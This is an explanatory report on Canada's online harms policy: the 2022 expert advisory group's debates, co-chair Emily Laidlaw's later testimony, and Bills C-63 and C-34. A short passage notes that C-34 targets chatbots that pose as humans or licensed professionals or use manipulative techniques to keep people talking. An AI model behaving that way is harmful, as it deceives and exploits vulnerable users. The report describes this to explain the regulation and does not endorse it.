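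On May 20, some experts argued that if the law exempted private messages, offenders could meet children or one another in public spaces, then move to a private channel before doing anything illegal, knowing that the company had no duty to act there.

A middle option was to require services to give users tools instead of scanning their messages. A service could let people report a message, or accept or refuse one before seeing it. Some members noted that this puts the burden on people already experiencing the problem. Such tools also help only when somebody objects to the message. Two offenders who willingly trade images will not report each other, and supporters of including private messages had this kind of case in mind.

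Some therefore wanted services to at least stop people from sending *known* child sexual abuse material. Services would have to use hash matching to check everyone's private attachments, though only for matches to that material. End-to-end encryption prevents a service from reading messages, so on encrypted services the check would have to run on the user's own device.

Others replied that regulating private communications would be difficult to justify under the Charter, given users' right to privacy. In April, officials wrote that "many" experts supported including private communications. In June, they wrote that "some" did and that "other experts" had privacy concerns. Support may have fallen as members considered the details, or fewer supporters may have raised the point again. In a report on its later roundtables, the Government of Canada explained that such labels reflected how many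 participants had raised a view, and that others may have shared it.

### Buffalo and proactive monitoring

On May 14, 2022, a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. The experts discussed the attack six days later. Some said that the attacker had become radicalized in online forums, uploaded a manifesto and livestreamed the shooting, and that this showed current moderation was no longer acceptable. Members also stressed that platforms should cooperate, since attackers often post the same material on several. Others warned against "golden-age nostalgia" and cited the Holocaust as a reminder that hatred spread widely before the internet.

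The attacker had also written about the plan on a private page. Some experts acknowledged that monitoring the page might have infringed the attacker's privacy rights, but said it could have prevented the attack. The livestream delay the experts suggested would only have limited the audience. Hash matching would not have found the plan, because it was new text with no earlier copy to match. A platform would have had to search private pages in general for signs of violence, then tell one serious plan apart from jokes, fiction and empty threats.

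Many members had called the proactive monitoring in the 2021 plan a problem for privacy and free expression. On April 21, officials recorded only warnings against encouraging general monitoring. On May 20, some members added that a service might justify monitoring for something specific, but that court decisions showed how hard it is to separate this from general monitoring. By June 10, officials recorded a split, with some experts wanting to compel services to monitor because it could prevent a violent attack. The Buffalo shooting may have changed some minds, but the summaries do not identify these experts or show whether they had held this view all along. Some experts supported monitoring only for egregious content such as child sexual abuse material.

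### Reporting to police and keeping data

A platform that had found the Buffalo page would also have had to decide whether to call the police. In Canadian Heritage's *Session Seven*, the worksheet for May 27, officials wrote that broad reporting duties would probably do more harm than good. But they worried that platforms might destroy evidence when they removed posts, so they suggested that a service notify the authorities when it removed content in a narrow category, such as terrorism, and reasonably suspected a risk of harm. The service would also preserve the data, including the user's identity, which the authorities could obtain with a judge's authorization.

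According to the Government of Canada's summary of the session, many experts accepted reporting and preservation only in very specific circumstances. Some proposed a threshold of imminent or serious violence, such as a user announcing a mass shooting. A few thought those words were too subjective, and some opposed any legal duty to report. A few argued that police could not act on everything they received. Some suggested voluntary reports instead.

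Many members feared that automated moderation and police bias would reinforce each other, bringing more police attention to marginalized people who had committed no crime. Some replied that offenders also target these communities, and that reports to police could protect them. By June 10, experts were warning that even a threshold of imminent harm could lead to over-policing, and some wanted the duty to report to apply only when a service had actual knowledge. Under such a rule, the platform would have had to report the Buffalo page only if it had already found the plan.

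Some experts were wary of any explicit duty to preserve data, because companies might collect more than they needed. A few suggested relying on platforms' appeals processes, since a service has to keep a post while it reviews a complaint. Others noted that investigators may need posts that nobody has appealed.

Child sexual abuse material was again a separate matter. Canada already had a law that required internet services to report it, and most experts wanted to strengthen that law instead of adding the duty to the new one. Some wanted to extend the period for preserving data from 21 days to 12 months. The RCMP's child exploitation centre had received 52,306 complaints, reports and requests for assistance in 2020–21, about six times as many as in 2013–14. A few experts supported giving police the names and addresses of customers to speed up investigations, with safeguards such as a court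 order. But police already needed a court order, and the officials' faster option would have saved time by removing that step.

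## Laidlaw's public account and what became of the advice

On July 18, 2022, five weeks after the last session, Laidlaw discussed the group for 48 minutes on Law Bytes, a podcast hosted by University of Ottawa law professor Michael Geist. They talked about how the group had worked, where it had agreed and disagreed, and what could come next. In his notes for the episode, *Co-Chair Emily Laidlaw on the Work of the Government's Expert Advisory Group* (2022), Geist objected that the media had concentrated on a "failure to achieve absolute consensus" in a group designed to hold different views. He thought the group had found common ground on several key issues.

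Patriquin's 2022 article about a panel struggling to define the problem is an example of the coverage Geist disliked. The summary of June 10 supports Geist on how the law should work and Patriquin on what it should cover. Officials recorded no dissent that day from the duty to act responsibly or the special duty to children, and the group had already reached consensus on a regulator. Officials also recorded splits over the list of harms, removal, private messages and an outside body for complaints. The group agreed on enough to design a statute around, but it is not surprising that journalists noticed the disputes, since their outcome would decide whose posts come down.

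### Laidlaw on Bill C-63

The government introduced Bill C-63, the Online Harms Act, on February 26, 2024, more than a year after the 19 roundtables of July to November 2022. Part 1 dealt with online services, while other parts proposed changes to criminal and human rights law on hatred.

In her opening statement on the bill to a House of Commons committee, Laidlaw said the group had spent considerable time on how to protect freedom of expression, and that the bill reflected "the graduated approach we recommended". The foundation was a duty to act responsibly, which required services to reduce the risk of exposure to harmful content but not to remove it. The next level was a special duty to protect children, which meant building safety into product design. Removal, the greatest interference with expression, applied only to child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent.

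The June 2022 summary supports this for the two duties, but it shows that the group had not agreed on removal. The members open to a narrow removal rule had mentioned calls for violence, whereas the bill's rule covers intimate images. Laidlaw probably meant that the group had recommended the gradation and the government had decided what to put at the top.

Laidlaw told the committee that Part 1, with amendments, was the best legal structure for addressing online harms. Her argument for having a law was mostly about how platforms are designed. She said social media companies are data and advertising businesses that can cause harm directly, through algorithms that push self-harm content or through endless scrolling and constant notifications. Canada had largely left them to govern themselves, with only a little defamation, privacy and competition law applying to them.

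Laidlaw considered three amendments crucial:

- Services should have to give due regard to fundamental rights when they reduce risks. Otherwise they might adopt "sloppy solutions in the name of safety" that hurt some users' rights more than others'. Officials had suggested something similar in the April 2022 worksheet.
- The duties should clearly cover algorithmic accountability and transparency, which she thought the bill covered only loosely.
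- The part on children should be based on the best interests of the child. She wanted addictive design added to the harms, and a narrower definition of content that induces children to harm themselves, so that it would not catch children exploring their identity.

She also listed hard choices for Parliament to debate, including which harms and services to cover, whether to create a new regulator or use an existing one, and how much to leave to codes of practice and regulations. The group had argued about all of these in 2022. Laidlaw still presented them to the committee as open questions, which suggests that the group's advice had not settled them.

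Parliament made little progress on the bill before it died in January 2025, when the government prorogued Parliament. Prorogation ends a session and kills unfinished bills.

### The group's return in 2026

According to Patriquin (2026), Canadian Heritage asked the experts for input again on February 26, 2026, as the government considered age limits for social media and the risks of AI chatbots. The issue had become urgent after the shootings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The culture minister, Marc Miller, met the members on March 11. The Government of Canada's (2026) news release lists all of the original twelve members except Pierre Trudel, Laidlaw's co-chair in 2022, and does not name a chair.

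The task was narrower this time. Miller wanted advice on a "limited and targeted set of issues" that had emerged since 2022, including chatbots and AI companions. The meetings ran from March to May. In June, the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* said that summaries would be available "soon", but none seem to have appeared by early December. This makes the 2026 advice harder to trace than the 2022 advice. Several members spoke to reporters, but they gave their own opinions.

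In rdnewsNOW's *Online harms bill should cover AI chatbots* (2026), a Canadian Press report from April 20, Laidlaw said she did not see how the government could bring back the legislation without addressing chatbots, which she said were "facilitating some of the most harm to vulnerable adults and children." Taylor Owen agreed that the bill should cover chatbots, and Lianna McDonald thought it would be "short-sighted" to leave them out.

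The group's 2022 discussions had not prepared the law for AI chatbots. Officials had then proposed to regulate services whose primary purpose is communication between people, which leaves chatbots out. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a brief from Owen's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University, makes the case for closing that gap. One of its two examples is the Tumbler Ridge attack, which killed eight people. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT several times in June 2025, months before the attack, and the company banned the account but never contacted the police. The other is xAI's chatbot Grok, which people used in January to generate millions of sexualized images of women and children without their consent.

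Tumbler Ridge also reopens the argument over reporting to police. The limits some members proposed in 2022, imminent violence and actual knowledge, would both be hard to apply here. A conversation months before an attack may not suggest imminent violence, and a company could dispute how much it knew when software flagged the conversation.

### The 2022 advice and the two bills

The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026, four years to the day after the group's last session. The bill revived much of C-63.

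| | Group's advice, 2022 | Bill C-63, 2024 | Bill C-34, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Duty to act responsibly, with a special duty to children | Both duties, for social media | Both duties, for social media and chatbots |
| Regulator | A regulator with powers to audit and penalize | Digital Safety Commission | Digital Safety Commission |
| List of harms | Divided over having a list | Seven types of content | The same seven |
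| Removal | Divided; clearest case was child sexual abuse material | Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | The same two, within 24 hours |
| Private messaging | Divided | Excluded | Excluded |
| Recourse | Independent ombudsperson; divided over a body that could order removal | Ombudsperson, and complaints to the Commission about the two types of content | Complaints to the Commission about the two types, after trying the service |

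Both bills followed the group's advice where its members had agreed, except on the ombudsperson. The government could claim that its own plans had prevailed, since it had chosen a risk-based approach before the group first met. The name of the duty is better evidence of the group's influence, because officials were still using "duty of care" in their April 2022 worksheet and many experts wanted to move away from that term. Not everyone has adopted the new name. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) calls the centrepiece of C-34 a "newly devised legal duty of care".

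Where the group was divided, the government usually chose the more cautious option. It excluded private messaging features and gave services no general duty to search for harmful content. These choices leave out the private exchanges between offenders that had worried some members.

The list of harms in C-34 is a compromise. Blakes' *Canada's Digital Safety Act* notes that the bill covers the same seven categories as C-63. Five come from the 2021 plan, and the two new ones are content that induces a child to self-harm and content used to bully a child. The list leaves out disinformation, which most members of the advisory group wanted to address in some way and which Laidlaw examined in her 2024 paper for the Foreign Interference Commission. The list matters less than it did in 2021, because for most categories a service has to reduce the risk of exposure, and only two have a deadline for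 removal.

Some of the definitions deal with problems that the experts had raised. In the bill's first-reading text, bullying content includes an "aggregate of content", so a service could not ignore a hundred nasty posts just because each one was mild. The definition is otherwise close to the Australian test that experts recommended, but it also requires reason to suspect that someone posted the content to threaten, intimidate or humiliate the child. Child sexual abuse material includes excerpts from abuse videos, if sharing them appears to perpetuate harm to the person shown. This would cover many of the harmless-looking images that offenders make by splitting up a video. There are exceptions for purposes such as education, medicine and art.

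C-34 would regulate social media services that reach a number of users set by cabinet. Cabinet could also designate smaller services that carry a significant risk of harmful content, a simple version of the experts' idea of weighing risk as well as size. In other ways, the bill is much narrower than they wanted. Providers of basic internet access have no duties for that service, and the category of "online services" excludes sites that mainly sell or advertise goods and services. Airbnb, which many experts had seen reasons to consider, would probably not be covered. Cabinet could add other kinds of online service only if they pose a significant risk to children, and those services would have only the duties to protect children and be transparent.

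The complaints process resembles the test that some members proposed in May 2022. A person would have to make their best efforts with the service before asking the Commission to order removal, and could do so only for child sexual abuse material or intimate images shared without consent. The Commission would therefore not have to rule on individual hate speech posts. Anyone in Canada could also make submissions about how a service is meeting its duties, which fits what the experts who wanted a regulator to hear about patterns rather than single posts had in mind.

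Support for victims would be less independent under C-34, though. C-63 included an ombudsperson's office, as the experts had recommended, but according to the official outline of C-34, the Commission that enforces the law would also support victims.

The 2021 plan set the maximum administrative penalty at 3% of global revenue, which a few experts thought too low. Bill C-63 raised the figure to 6%, and Bill C-34 lowers it again. According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*, the maximum is now $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and the most serious offences carry fines of up to $20 million or 5%.

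For chatbots, the government wrote a separate version of the duty to act responsibly. A service would have to reduce the risk that its chatbot produces harmful content or behaves harmfully, such as by posing as a human or a licensed professional, or by using manipulative techniques to keep people talking. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* explains that if a user expressed an intention to self-harm or hurt others, the service would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to support from a person. That could help someone in distress, but it would not by itself warn anyone about a user who ignored the offer and went on planning an attack.

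### Age limits

The members who spoke in April agreed much less about age limits than about chatbots. McDonald's organization, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, "unequivocally" supported delaying children's access to social media, and McDonald cited evidence of developmental harm. Vivek Krishnamurthy thought an age limit was the wrong approach, because teenagers get around restrictions and social media harms adults too. Krishnamurthy wanted to regulate harmful design instead, such as algorithms built to maximize the time people spend on a platform.

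Laidlaw's position was between theirs. She noted that public opinion favoured bans and said "that ship might have sailed". But she thought that social media matters to young people and that banning children under 13 is very different from banning everyone under 16. She was open to some kind of age limit for much younger children, if the government did it carefully.

Owen suggested a restriction that would last until a regulator existed and companies had shown that they complied with the law. C-34 is closest to this idea. The government intends to set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, and the Commission could exempt a service that has established sufficient safeguards for children. Without the summaries of the spring meetings, it is impossible to tell whether the government got the idea from Owen, the group or somewhere else.

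The order of events has become the main point of dispute. According to MediaPolicy.ca, the ban would start first, and exemptions would follow once the Commission had approved a service's digital safety plan. The Commission might not yet be running when the ban began. Platforms would have to check the ages of all Canadians. They could use search and posting history to confirm most adults' ages, but people close to 16 would need photo identification or a face scan. The blog also predicts a Charter challenge and notes that a challenge to a similar ban succeeded in France.

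According to the blog, Laidlaw testified to the House of Commons heritage committee that the ban should be delayed until the Commission could review safety plans and grant exemptions. Fewer people would then have to prove their age, although pornography sites would still have to check. Owen's order is almost the reverse. It gives companies a strong reason to improve quickly, since they lose young users until they do. But that incentive does little until someone can approve a good plan, so Laidlaw's order seems better on this point. If the ban waits, though, a slow government could put off protection for years.

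Parliament may not need to amend the bill to follow Laidlaw's advice. According to the summary printed with C-34, the minimum age applies only "if provided for by regulations", so cabinet could presumably wait for the Commission before making the regulation. An amendment would require cabinet to wait.

### C-34 in committee

The House began second reading debate on October 21, 2026. When opposition MPs asked what standards a platform would have to meet for an exemption, Miller said the regulator would work out the guidelines. Geist (2026), in *Regulator First, Rules Later*, criticized this answer and counted roughly 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to cabinet and a Commission that does not yet exist. One MP defended the approach by saying that a bill settling every issue would run to 1,500 pages, which Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, found implausible.

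The group had the same argument in 2022 over how much the statute should spell out. Laidlaw proposes a middle course to the committee, in which the bill would state that safety plans must address "addictive design, recommender systems, content moderation processes and interactive safeguards". Companies would then know what the Commission will look for, while the details could still come later. She had asked for much the same on algorithms and addictive design in C-63, so the new bill evidently did not satisfy her on either.

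Her most recent long interview, *Online Harms and AI with Emily Laidlaw* (PolCommTech.ca, 2026), came out on November 25 on the podcast *Wonks and War Rooms*. She and the host, Elizabeth Dubois, discussed who should regulate online harms and who should appoint the regulator, along with free speech, access to justice and the politicization of the issue. She had told MPs that the choice of regulator was one of the questions to debate in C-63.

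In committee, free speech has come up mostly in discussions of hatred. C-34 defines hateful content as content likely to foment "detestation or vilification", and excludes content that merely offends or expresses dislike. The Conservatives want the stricter wording of the criminal law. The government can reply that the bill sends nobody to prison and does not require services to remove hate speech. Owen, also a witness, asked Conservative MPs, "do I have a Charter right to receive amplified information?" This is a good answer to complaints about a platform demoting a post, but not about a platform deleting one to be safe. Members of the advisory group had worried about such deletions in 2022, and large fines make them more likely.

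Other members' organizations have taken sides more openly. McDonald's organization, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, is campaigning for the bill with a page titled *Canada needs Bill C-34 to help protect children online*.

By December 5, the committee had one day of testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year. Miller repeatedly told members he was open to amendments. The Liberals have a majority, so the minister can decide which ones pass. He did not endorse Laidlaw's when he appeared on December 1.
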